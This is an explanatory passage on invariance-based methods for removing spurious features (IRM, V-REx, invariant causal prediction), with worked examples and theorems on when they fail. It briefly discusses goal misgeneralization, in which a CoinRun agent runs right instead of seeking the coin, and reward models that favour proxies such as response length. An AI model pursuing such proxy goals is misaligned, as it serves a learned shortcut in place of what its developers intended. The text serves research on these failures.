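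It is less clear how spurious features interact in large networks outside such controlled tests. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method for suppressing several spurious features in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but leaves this question open. One hypothesis in the paper is that a weak spurious feature can reduce a model's reliance on a strong one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that removing the known features can lead a model to exploit unknown ones, which the usual evaluations don't check for.

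Alavi's largest test shows how much such an evaluation could miss. Alavi suppressed four of the test's eight spurious features. On images where only the other four were misleading, accuracy fell by 42.4 points. A designer who knew about only the first four would have had no group in which to measure that drop.

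## How do environment-based methods look for a feature nobody has named?

Environment-based methods keep the features that predict the label in the same way in every environment and discard the others. The designer has to supply environments in which the spurious feature's reliability differs, but does not have to name the feature. These methods can work as intended on small constructed problems. Few experiments have tested them on agents, and recent methods for reward models mostly use parts of the idea.

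### Invariant causal prediction

The idea behind environment-based methods comes from research on causal inference. Rain wets the pavement in every city. Umbrellas also tend to appear when the pavement is wet, but less so in cities where people prefer hoods. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this difference into a statistical test. The test relies on the fact that a variable keeps the same relation to its direct causes when conditions elsewhere change, provided nothing interferes with the variable itself.

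Their method, invariant causal prediction, starts with a target and a list of candidate causes. It goes through every subset $S$ of the candidates and tests whether the target depends on $S$ in the same way in all environments. In a linear model, this means that the coefficients are the same and the remaining errors have the same distribution. The method then reports only the candidates that appear in every subset that passes:

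$$\hat{S} = \bigcap_{S \text{ passes}} S.$$

The set of true direct causes should be among the subsets that pass, so a candidate that appears in every passing subset must be a true cause. If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5 percent of the time, the chance of reporting any false cause is also at most 5 percent.

One of their examples comes from experiments that disabled individual genes. One gene's activity varied more in these experiments than under normal conditions, so the empty subset failed the test. Once the researchers accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing only the second gene passed.

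With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so every subset of variables passes, including the empty one, and the method identifies no causes. With more environments, fewer subsets pass and the method can identify more causes. The designer doesn't need to know what differs between the environments, but can't divide the data arbitrarily. Peters and colleagues allow splitting a dataset by a variable that the target does not influence, such as one that precedes it in time. A CoinRun designer could therefore split the levels by generator, but not the runs by final score.

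### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful variables, but no single pixel of a photograph causes people to label it "cow". The method also tests subsets of the variables, and the number of subsets doubles with each variable added. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduced IRM to avoid both problems by learning the features. They also criticized the common practice of shuffling all the data together. For example, the handwritten digits used to make the MNIST dataset came from different writers under different conditions, and shuffling them removed the information about which patterns were stable across writers.

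IRM divides a model into a feature map $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Let $R^e$ be the average error in environment $e$, also called the risk. The IRM problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

The sum favours accurate predictions. The constraint requires that no other classifier using the same features does better in any environment. If $\Phi$ includes a spurious feature, the best classifier usually relies on it more in environments where it is more reliable. No single classifier is then optimal in every environment, so $\Phi$ must exclude the feature to meet the constraint.

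Checking the constraint directly would mean solving a separate training problem for each environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ produces the prediction, and $w$ is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The first term is the ordinary training error. The gradient in the second term measures how the error in environment $e$ would change if all predictions were scaled slightly up or down. It is zero when no slight rescaling would reduce the error. Squaring it prevents predictions that are too cautious in one environment from offsetting predictions that are too confident in another. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much this penalty counts, and at zero only the training error remains.

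A more obvious penalty, the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment, is a poor guide for training. Arjovsky and colleagues showed in a simple linear example that this distance jumps at exactly the solution they wanted.

### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues' main test was Coloured MNIST, in which the handwritten digits are red or green. The task is to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They flipped 25 percent of the labels at random, so even a model that reads every digit correctly would be right only 75 percent of the time. They then gave each image the colour that matched its label, except in 20 percent of the images in one training environment and 10 percent in the other. Colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit does in both training environments. In the test environment, the colour doesn't match the label in 90 percent of the images.

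*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem to two bits, so its solutions can be worked out by hand. The label $Y$, the digit signal $X_1$ and the colour signal $X_2$ are each either 1 or −1. The digit signal is wrong 25 percent of the time, and the colour signal is wrong 10 percent of the time in one environment and 20 percent in the other. The prediction $\hat{y}$ can be any number, and its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\hat{y}-Y)^2$.

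With this loss, the best prediction for any input is the average label of the examples with that input. ERM pools the two environments, where colour is wrong 15 percent of the time overall. When the digit signal is 1 and the colour signal is −1, it predicts

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.15 - 0.25 \times 0.85}{0.75 \times 0.15 + 0.25 \times 0.85} \approx -0.31.$$

The negative sign means that the prediction follows colour. When the signals agree, ERM predicts 0.89 or −0.89, so its prediction always has the same sign as the colour signal.

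This solution violates the IRM constraint. For the same input with conflicting digit and colour, the best prediction is −0.50 in the first environment and −0.14 in the second. Using colour alone also violates the constraint, because the best prediction for a colour signal of 1 is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. Using the digit alone meets it, because the best prediction for a given digit signal, either 0.5 or −0.5, is the same in both environments. The only other rule that meets the constraint is to predict 0 every time, which has a higher loss, so IRM uses the digit.

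| How often colour is wrong | ERM | IRM | Always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent (training) | 0.167 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 20 percent (training) | 0.269 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 90 percent (test) | 0.985 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

ERM has the lower loss in both training environments, so a designer who looked only at training loss would choose it. But when the colour correlation reverses, ERM does much worse than a rule that ignores the input.

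The same example illustrates how the IRMv1 penalty works. ERM's predictions are slightly underconfident in the first environment, where the gradient is −0.042, and overconfident in the second, where it is +0.042. These gradients cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM reaches this solution. The penalty is the sum of their squares, which is only 0.0036, while switching to the digit raises the total training loss by 0.31. The penalty weight $\lambda$ therefore has to exceed about 87 before the digit rule has a lower penalized loss than the ERM solution.

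Arjovsky and colleagues trained neural networks on the actual images and found the same pattern. ERM was 87.4 percent accurate in the training environments and 17.1 percent accurate in the test environment. For IRM, the figures were 70.8 and 66.9 percent. A network trained on grey images, and so unable to use colour, was 73.0 percent accurate in the test environment.

The researchers gave IRM no colour annotations, but they trained it on two environments in which colour's reliability differed. If colour had been wrong 15 percent of the time in both, the ERM solution would have been optimal in each environment, and IRM would have reached the same solution. The researchers knew about colour and created the difference on purpose. A designer who doesn't know the spurious feature has to hope that its reliability varies between the available sources of data. Even then the method may fail, since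 Kamath and colleagues found other error rates at which IRMv1 does worse than ERM.

### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a different requirement, which is that the model's error should be equal in every environment. Their method, V-REx, adds the variance of the errors to the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta} \ \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(\theta) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^m(\theta)\big).$$

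Here $m$ is the number of environments and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. In the two-bit problem, the ERM solution has losses of 0.167 and 0.269, while the digit rule has 0.375 in both environments. Among rules that treat the two labels symmetrically, the digit rule is the best one with equal losses. To reach it, training has to increase the loss in both environments, and more so in the one where colour worked better.

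Group DRO minimizes the largest error across groups. If the environments serve as the groups, this does not push the model to give up colour, because the larger of the two ERM losses, 0.269, is still below the loss of 0.375 without colour. When Krueger and colleagues compared these methods on Coloured MNIST, test accuracy was 22.3 percent for group DRO, 66.9 percent for IRM and 68.7 percent for V-REx, though they acknowledge that some of the results involved tuning on the test set. On standard benchmarks, where they chose the model without using the test environment, V-REx and IRM did about as well as ERM.

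Equal errors and a shared optimal classifier are different requirements. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a target $Y$ equals its cause $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

Suppose that $\sigma^2$ is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $\hat{Y} = X_1$ in both, so this rule meets the IRM constraint. With both inputs, the best coefficient on $X_2$ is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, so using both violates the constraint. But V-REx penalizes the correct rule, $\hat{Y} = X_1$, because its average squared error is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. Invariant causal prediction would also reject this rule, because its errors have different distributions in the two environments.

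V-REx has the advantage over IRM when environments also differ in how common each kind of input is. Krueger and colleagues built three versions of Coloured MNIST with this added difference, for example by making some digits rarer in one environment, and V-REx clearly outperformed IRM on all three. A designer who doesn't know how the environments differ will have trouble knowing which method's requirement is appropriate.

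### Invariance for agents

Arjovsky and colleagues suggested treating reinforcement learning episodes as environments. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) developed a method for agents in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, and Lyle's doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), describes it in more detail. The method assumes that all environments have the same underlying states, dynamics and rewards, but differ in what the agent observes. A dishwashing robot, for example, may work in kitchens with different wallpaper. The aim is to learn a state abstraction, a reduced description of the situation that leaves out the wallpaper but keeps everything that affects the reward.

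The method has to find the variables that affect future rewards as well as the current one. In CartPole, a task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but future rewards also depend on how fast both are moving. The method therefore applies invariant causal prediction repeatedly. It first finds the variables that predict the reward, then the variables that predict each of those at the next time step, and continues until it finds no new ones.

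Lyle tested this on a simple simulated system with three variables, using data from three training environments with different noise. The reward depended on $x_1$ and $x_2$, while $x_3$ was a noisy copy of the previous value of $x_2$. The method correctly selected $x_1$ and $x_2$. Lyle then set $x_3$ to new values. A linear model with only the selected variables made no errors, while a model with all three made larger errors the further $x_3$ moved from its usual range.

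Images require a different approach because they do not come as a list of variables. Lyle trained an encoder, a network that compresses each image, alongside a classifier that learned to identify the environment from the compressed version. The encoder was trained to make this classifier fail while keeping the information that two other networks used to predict rewards and what would happen next. With two training environments that differed in background colour, this method predicted a simulated robot's movements against new backgrounds better than a model trained on the pooled data. With only one training environment, the encoding apparently still included the background. Lyle also tried IRM and found it very sensitive to its settings.

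In another test, an agent learned to swing up and balance a pole. Its observations included copies of the true state, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test. Lyle added noise to the true state, which gave the agent a reason to rely on the copies. The gap between training and test performance was much smaller with the encoder method than with ordinary training or IRM. Krueger and colleagues also added spurious features to the observations in simulated control tasks, and V-REx did better than IRM and ERM in both tasks in their main results.

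In all of these experiments, the spurious feature is an input that does not affect the reward. The wrong goal in CoinRun is harder to remove this way. The agent's position helps determine whether it touches the coin, so it is a cause of the reward, and a state abstraction would keep it. An agent that knows its position can still learn to run to the right. Similarly, in the keys-and-chests experiment, the method would keep the keys, but the agent could still learn to collect more of them than it needs.

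CoinRun also differs from Coloured MNIST because the coin always predicts reward, while the digit predicts the wrong label a quarter of the time. So if the level generators put the coin in different places, ordinary training (ERM) already favours the coin. Arjovsky and colleagues expect ERM to be especially useful when some rule makes no errors in any environment, although ERM may need data from many environments. IRM helps more when the intended signal is noisy and the proxy predicts reward better on average.

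### Environments for language models

Developers train reward models on human preferences, which are a noisy signal of this kind. The environments could be different groups of annotators, languages or periods of data collection. Suppose that annotators choose the more accurate response 75 percent of the time in two groups, but the longer response 90 percent of the time in one group and 80 percent in the other. If accuracy and length are otherwise unrelated, this is the two-bit problem with length in place of colour, and IRM would favour accuracy. But if one group also cares more about accuracy than the other group does, accuracy will fail the same test, even though it is the core feature.

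For agents that write software, the environments could be codebases or simulators built by separate teams, which are less likely to share the same accidental regularity. For factual claims, *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) suggests using independent sources of information as environments. If the claim that Berlin is the capital of France appears many times in a language model's training data, ordinary training makes the model more likely to repeat it. Comparing newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers would show that the claim does not hold across sources. Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's creators, concedes that evidence of IRM outperforming ERM was limited and that there is no general recipe for choosing environments.

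*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trains a reward model on human preferences from a source domain and unlabelled text from a target domain. The training teaches the model to predict the source-domain preferences and makes its internal representations of the two domains more alike. Because the target domain has no preference labels, the method cannot check whether a feature predicts preferences equally well in both. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that matching representations can impose the wrong invariance, since the core feature may be more common in one environment than in another. Lyle's image encoder carries a similar risk.

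The original penalties are still used elsewhere. *RMBRec* (2026) applies IRMv1 and the V-REx penalty to a recommender system, treating different kinds of user behaviour as environments. Both penalties gave substantially better results than the same system without one, and V-REx did better than IRMv1. However, these results concern predicting users' choices, which is easier to check than whether an agent has learned the intended goal.

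Other recent work on reward models uses the language of causes and invariance but starts from a named feature. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains a reward model to be independent of a specified variable, such as response length. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in demographic wording. One of its methods scores the same response under both prompts and averages the two rewards, so a preference that appears under only one prompt raises the reward less. To build these pairs, developers must already suspect that demographic wording affects the reward.

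## When does comparing environments fail to expose the feature?

Comparing environments cannot expose a spurious feature that predicts the label equally well in all of them. More data or more environments of the same kind would not help. This matters most for a wrong goal nobody anticipated, because such a goal may depend on a feature nobody thought to vary. Even when the feature varies, the comparison can fail if the environments differ in too few ways. The practical version of IRM also enforces a weaker condition than the one that motivated it. Defenders of IRM have good answers to some of these objections, but not to the problem of a feature that predicts equally well in every environment.

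### A feature that is equally reliable everywhere

In the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, IRM discards colour because its error rate differs between the two training environments. Suppose instead that colour is wrong 10 percent of the time in both, while the digit signal is still wrong 25 percent of the time. When both signals are 1, the best prediction is

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.90 - 0.25 \times 0.10}{0.75 \times 0.90 + 0.25 \times 0.10} \approx 0.93,$$

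and when the digit signal is 1 but the colour signal is −1, it is

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.10 - 0.25 \times 0.90}{0.75 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.90} = -0.50.$$

The other two cases have the same values with opposite signs. ERM learns these predictions, which always follow the colour. They are the best possible predictions in both environments, so they satisfy the IRM constraint. The digit rule satisfies it too, but IRM picks the rule with the lowest training loss among those that do.

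| Rule | Loss in both training environments | Loss when colour is wrong 90 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| ERM and IRM | 0.161 | 1.181 |
| Digit only | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The IRMv1 penalty is zero for the ERM solution, so no choice of $\lambda$ changes the result. V-REx also keeps this solution, because its errors are equal in the two environments. Invariant causal prediction would at least avoid a wrong answer. Every subset of the two signals, including the empty one, passes its test, so it would report no causes. The designer would then learn that the data cannot settle the question.

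The argument does not depend on these numbers. Let $f^*(x)$ be the average label of examples with input $x$, and suppose it is the same in every environment. With squared loss, no rule $f$ beats it anywhere:

$$R^e(f^*) \le R^e(f) \quad \text{for every environment } e \text{ and every } f.$$

The rule $f^*$ therefore meets the constraint and has the lowest possible total error, so ERM and IRM have the same solution. This holds for any number of environments, no matter how much their inputs differ.

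Suppose a CoinRun designer builds a hundred level generators that vary the scenery, the terrain, the enemies and the length of the level, but all put the coin at the right end. A model that predicts reward from the agent's position alone and a model that uses the coin would both make no errors in any environment. Both meet the IRM constraint with the same loss, so IRM does not favor either one, and neither does ordinary training. Adding a hundred more generators would not change this unless at least one of them moved the coin.

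Dividing the existing levels differently doesn't help either. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random subsets of a dataset follow the same distribution and so are not diverse environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a linear model with Gaussian noise, no amount of data identifies the core features if the spurious features have the same relation to the label in every environment.

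One of their experiments seems to contradict this. On a version of Coloured MNIST in which colour was equally reliable in all the training environments, worst-group accuracy was 61 percent for IRM and 54 percent for ERM. Comparing environments cannot explain the gap, so the IRM penalty may have helped in some other way, for example by making the network's predictions less confident.

### When IRM has an advantage over ordinary training

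Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, worked out which kinds of data favour IRM. Under covariate shift, where the environments differ in their inputs but the same input always has the same average label, IRM and ERM approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data. When the label causes a spurious feature, or a hidden cause influences both, ERM keeps using the spurious feature even with unlimited data, while IRM can get close to the right rule.

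They tested this on four versions of Coloured MNIST. In the original, colour is an effect of the label. In the second, a hidden cause links colour and label, and the third combines both mechanisms. In the fourth, the correlation comes only from which images the researchers selected. IRM did much better than ERM on the first three, but neither was clearly better on the fourth.

CoinRun is closer to the last case. An agent that sees the whole level sees its own position and the coin, which together determine the reward in the same way in every level. Moving the coin changes which situations occur but not how much reward each one brings. So there is no theoretical reason to expect IRM to beat ordinary training on the reward, even if the generators put the coin in different places.

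Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) proved in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* that if a single classifier is best in every environment, telling the model which environment an example comes from cannot lower the best achievable error. They suggest that this explains why ordinary training on pooled data is hard to beat on the standard image benchmarks.

### A core feature that makes no errors

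In goal misgeneralization, the training reward is correct, so the core feature predicts it perfectly. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) showed in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that both ERM and IRM can fail in such cases, even if the spurious feature's reliability varies and there are infinitely many environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ERM to do well in these cases.

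In their example, the core feature $x_c$ is 0 or 1 and always equals the label. The spurious feature $x_s$ is also 0 or 1 and usually agrees with it, though how often depends on the environment. A linear classifier predicts 1 when

$$w_c x_c + w_s x_s \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(w_c + w_s).$$

Every classifier with $w_c > |w_s|$ gets every training example right. For example, weights of 3 and 2 give a threshold of 2.5, which only examples with $x_c = 1$ reach. No classifier can make fewer than zero errors, so all of these classifiers meet the IRM constraint when the loss is the number of mistakes. But if $x_s$ takes the value 4 in a new environment, the classifier in the example predicts 1 even when $x_c = 0$, because the spurious feature alone contributes 8. Only a classifier with $w_s = 0$ avoids such errors for every value of $x_s$, and it fits the training data no better than the others.

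Ahuja and colleagues add a second requirement, an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the learned features carry. With weights of 3 and 2, the weighted sum takes four values in training, but only two if the classifier ignores $x_s$, so the bottleneck favours the safe rule. They prove that combining the two requirements works whether or not the core features fully determine the label, provided that the environments do not differ too much. Linear classification needs some such limit because no algorithm can guarantee success if core features can take values outside the training range.

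An information bottleneck would not solve the original CoinRun problem, because reaching the coin and reaching the end carry exactly the same information in training. The bottleneck might discourage a model from tracking both, but it would not indicate which one to drop.

Error-free core features are also common outside games. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most human-labelled datasets have them, because people label a digit by its shape and ignore its colour. Coloured MNIST is an exception because some of its labels were deliberately flipped.

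### Fewer environments than spurious features

Suppose now that the core feature is imperfect and the spurious features do vary, which is the situation IRM was designed for. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many environments it then needs. In their model, the label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the core features $z_c$ and spurious features $z_e$ follow Gaussian distributions around averages that depend on the label:

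$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The core averages $\mu_c$ and the noise level $\sigma_c$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary. The learner receives only an input $x = f(z_c, z_e)$ that mixes the features without losing information. It has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments.

With linear mixing and $d_e$ spurious dimensions, the rule that uses only the core features is the best solution to the IRM problem if and only if the number of environments $E$ is greater than $d_e$. When $E \le d_e$, some rule that uses spurious features also meets the constraint and has a lower training loss. Both directions assume that the environments are not arranged in some special way.

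Suppose, for example, that there are two spurious features, background and lighting, each with a noise variance of 1. Their averages are $(2, 1)$ in the first environment and $(1, 2)$ in the second, so each feature is more reliable in one environment than in the other. But their sum divided by $\sqrt{2}$ has an average of 2.12 and a variance of 1 in both environments. The best classifier for this combined feature is the same in both, so IRM has no basis for discarding it.

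Suppose the core feature is a single number with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 1, and both labels are equally common. The table compares three rules that meet the constraint. In the test environment, the two spurious features have averages of $-2$ and $-1$.

| Rule | Errors in both training environments | Errors in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Combined spurious feature only | 1.7% | 98.3% |
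| Core and combined spurious feature | 0.5% | 81% |

IRM with linear features would select the last rule. Ordinary training of a linear classifier would too, because in this symmetric example the best fit to the pooled data also gives background and lighting equal weights.

The second rule is an example of another theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues. When there are no more environments than spurious dimensions, at least one rule that uses only spurious features meets the constraint. This rule makes fewer errors than the core features in every training environment where the combined spurious signal is strong enough. With balanced labels, the signal is strong enough when its mean divided by its standard deviation is greater than the same ratio for the core features. This failure is therefore more serious than a sound rule picking up a little spurious information.

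A third environment with averages of, say, $(3, 3)$ would expose the combination, because its average would be 4.24 instead of 2.12. Each environment adds one equation that a hidden combination must satisfy, and when there are more equations than spurious dimensions, usually no combination satisfies them all. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more spurious dimensions than environments.

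### The case for a few environments

The original theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues also requires more environments as the number of input dimensions grows, but they call this requirement pessimistic. In their experiments, two environments were often enough. They suggest that in many problems, predictions cannot match across even two environments unless the model has found the causal features.

Coloured MNIST does not test this, since it has one spurious feature and two environments and so satisfies the condition $E > d_e$. The IRM paper's other experiment is stronger evidence. Its inputs contained ten causes and ten effects of the target, with only three training environments. IRM estimated the weights of both more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction did in all eight versions of the task. However, the environments differed only in one number, the noise level, so the effects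 could not vary independently of one another.

Kamath and colleagues show that two environments can be enough. Suppose that the inputs and labels can take only finitely many values, that a few parameters determine the environment, and that every probability is an analytic function of these parameters, which is a strong form of smoothness. Then, for almost any two environments, a rule that meets the full IRM constraint in both will meet it in the whole family. Continuity alone does not guarantee this. In another of their examples, infinitely many environments from one quarter of a parameter's range fail to determine which rules are invariant over the rest.

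The number of environments needed depends on how many independent ways the spurious features can change. If only colour changes, two environments can be enough. A designer who doesn't know the spurious features can't count them, and so can't tell whether a given set of environments is enough.

### Rules that change outside the training data

The threshold applies to linear features. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a more pessimistic result for neural networks, which are not linear. They constructed a rule that uses only the core features when the spurious features have values typical of the training environments. For any other input, it uses all the features, as ERM does. Nearly all the training data have these typical values, so the rule's IRMv1 penalty is almost the same as that of a rule that always uses only the core features.

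The share of training inputs on which this rule departs from the ideal one is at most

$$p = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big),$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets how large a region counts as typical. With $\epsilon = 2$ and 100 spurious dimensions, that is fewer than four inputs in a million. On those few inputs the spurious features improve the predictions, so the rule can even have a slightly lower training loss than the ideal one. But in an environment far from all the training ones, it matches ERM on almost every input. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong about 97 percent of the time. Similar results hold for related methods, including V-REx.

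This proves that such a rule exists, but not that training would find it. A network might instead learn the simpler rule that uses the core features everywhere. Kamath and colleagues also note that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the model in effect memorize where each one lies.

Rosenfeld and colleagues reply that if the training environments cover the range of future ones, ERM should do well too, which leaves little for IRM to improve. Coloured MNIST is an exception where IRM has some room to help, because training includes every combination of digit and colour but not the reversed correlation used in the test. A CoinRun agent is worse off, because its training includes no levels with the coin away from the end.

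### What the practical version of IRM misses

All of this assumes that training enforces the IRM constraint. IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all predictions by the same number would reduce the error. Kamath and colleagues found that this weaker test can accept rules that the full constraint forbids.

Their example changes the error rates in the two-bit problem. The digit signal is now wrong only 10 percent of the time. The colour signal is wrong 20 percent of the time in one training environment, 25 percent in the other, and 90 percent in the test environment. The table gives each method's predictions when the digit signal is 1, followed by its losses. "Practical IRM" is the solution that IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ grows.

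| | Colour agrees | Colour conflicts | Loss, 20% | Loss, 25% | Loss, 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Practical IRM relies on colour more than ERM does, although it is meant to remove that reliance. This happens because two errors cancel out. When the signals agree, it predicts 0.96, which is slightly too high because the best predictions in the two environments are 0.95 and 0.93. When they conflict, it predicts 0.29, which is too low because the best predictions are 0.38 and 0.50. Scaling all the predictions up would worsen the first error and scaling them down would worsen the second, so the penalty is zero.

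More environments don't solve this. Let $\beta$ be the colour error rate, $a$ the prediction when both signals are 1, and $b$ the prediction when the digit signal is 1 and the colour signal is −1. For rules that treat the two labels symmetrically, the penalty is zero when

$$(0.9 - 0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1 + 0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9 - \beta)\,a + (\beta - 0.1)\,b.$$

Both sides of the equation are linear in $\beta$, so if they are equal at two error rates, they are equal at every error rate. A rule that passes in two environments therefore passes in all of them. Four rules pass: the digit rule, the rule that always predicts 0, the rule in the table, and the same rule with $a$ and $b$ swapped. Training picks the one with the lowest loss, which is the rule in the table as long as colour is wrong less than about 28 percent of the time in the training environments.

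The same algebra explains why the original Coloured MNIST did not reveal the problem. The two extra solutions exist only if the digit signal is wrong less than about 15 percent of the time, and in that dataset it was wrong 25 percent of the time.

The failure is also milder than it appears from the losses. All three rules in the table still follow the digit when the signals conflict, so they are all right 90 percent of the time in the test environment and differ only in their confidence. That difference could still matter for a reward model, because its numerical scores determine what an agent learns.

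Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on images with these error rates. IRMv1 lost its advantage, with about the same test loss as ERM, although the theory predicts that it would do worse than ERM if optimization were perfect. Its disadvantage became clearer when the network processed the digit and the colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit problem.

The full constraint can also fail, because more than one rule may satisfy it. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, two features each have a stable relation to the label when used alone, but not when used together. A rule based on the first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while a rule based on the second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second rule, which is worse wherever $\theta$ is positive.

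### Finite data

With real data, even the correct rule rarely satisfies the constraint exactly. Suppose the digit signal is wrong 25 percent of the time in each of three environments, but the rates in small samples are 24.5, 25.5 and 25.1 percent. The best predictions from the digit are then 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498. These differ, so a strict constraint rules out the digit. When Kamath and colleagues slightly perturbed the error rates this way, practical IRM's only remaining solution was to predict 0 every time.

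A moderate penalty allows such differences, so $\lambda$ must be high enough to discourage the use of colour but not so high that the model stops predicting anything. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

In a 2020 analysis, Ahuja and colleagues partly defend IRM. They allow the penalty to be as large as a small number $\varepsilon$ and prove that, for certain linear and polynomial models, IRM then finds a rule close to the right one from a finite sample. The distance between the two rules shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, while the amount of data needed grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the distance takes about 16 times as much data by this bound. The guarantee also needs many environments, and their number grows like $n^p$ for a polynomial of degree $p$ in $n$ input dimensions.

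### Why diversity matters more than number

The example with background and lighting needed a third environment, but one with averages of $(1.5, 1.5)$, halfway between the first two, would not expose the combined feature. The feature's average would again be 2.12.

Zhou and colleagues make this precise. They measure the diversity of environments with a separation parameter $\gamma$. In the simplest case, where the environments only shift the averages of the spurious features, it is the largest difference in any single feature's average between any two environments:

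$$\gamma = \max_{e,e'} \big\| \mu^{(e)} - \mu^{(e')} \big\|_\infty.$$

If the shifts depend on the label, as in the example, the definition compares each spurious feature's average among examples with the same core features. A large $\gamma$ means that at least one spurious feature varies a lot, but a combination of features may still stay constant. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a directional condition, based on the matrix

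$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e<e'} \big(\mu^{(e)} - \mu^{(e')}\big)\big(\mu^{(e)} - \mu^{(e')}\big)^{\top},$$

where $\mu^{(e)}$ gives the strength of each spurious feature's link to the label in environment $e$. If this matrix has full rank, every combination of spurious features differs between some pair of environments, and the core features are identifiable except in rare special cases. With averages of $(2,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1.5,1.5)$, every difference is a multiple of $(1,-1)$. The rank is 1 instead of 2, and the sum of the features never changes.

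Full rank requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, which matches the threshold Rosenfeld and colleagues found. Fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features vary in a more limited way, as defenders of IRM argue.

Diversity also affects how much data is necessary. With $k$ core dimensions out of $d$ in total and $|\mathcal{E}|$ environments, the critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

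$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

provided that the environments vary enough in every direction. Well below this number, no method can reliably recover the core features. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, while doubling the separation divides it by four. A few very different environments can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

In the simulations, a method correctly selected 20 percent of core features when $\gamma$ was 0.1 and 100 percent when it was 0.6. In another comparison, ten times as much data raised the share from 70 to 100 percent. These gains are not directly comparable because the starting points differ, but diversity clearly made a large difference.

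Zhou and colleagues suggest checking how diverse the training environments are before blaming the algorithm. For each feature the network has learned, a developer can calculate how much its correlation with the label varies between environments. If the correlations barely vary, collecting more diverse data is likely to help more than collecting more of the same kind. The check is useful, but it cannot identify a spurious feature whose correlation with the label never varied. In the original CoinRun levels, the correlation for the position of the right end would look as stable as the correlation for the coin.

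### A possible computational barrier

Even if the environments contain enough information to identify the core features, finding them may take too long. Zhou and colleagues constructed problems in which an exhaustive search succeeds with a reasonable amount of data but, under one assumption, no efficient algorithm does. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

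The argument assumes that when a label depends on one combination of a few variables hidden among many, no efficient algorithm can find even an approximation of that combination. Related results about hidden patterns in random networks motivate the assumption but do not imply it. The researchers added to each example a spurious feature whose link to the label differed between environments. An efficient way to recover the core feature from these data would also find the hidden combination, which the assumption rules out. Two environments are enough for the construction, so the difficulty does not come from having too few environments.

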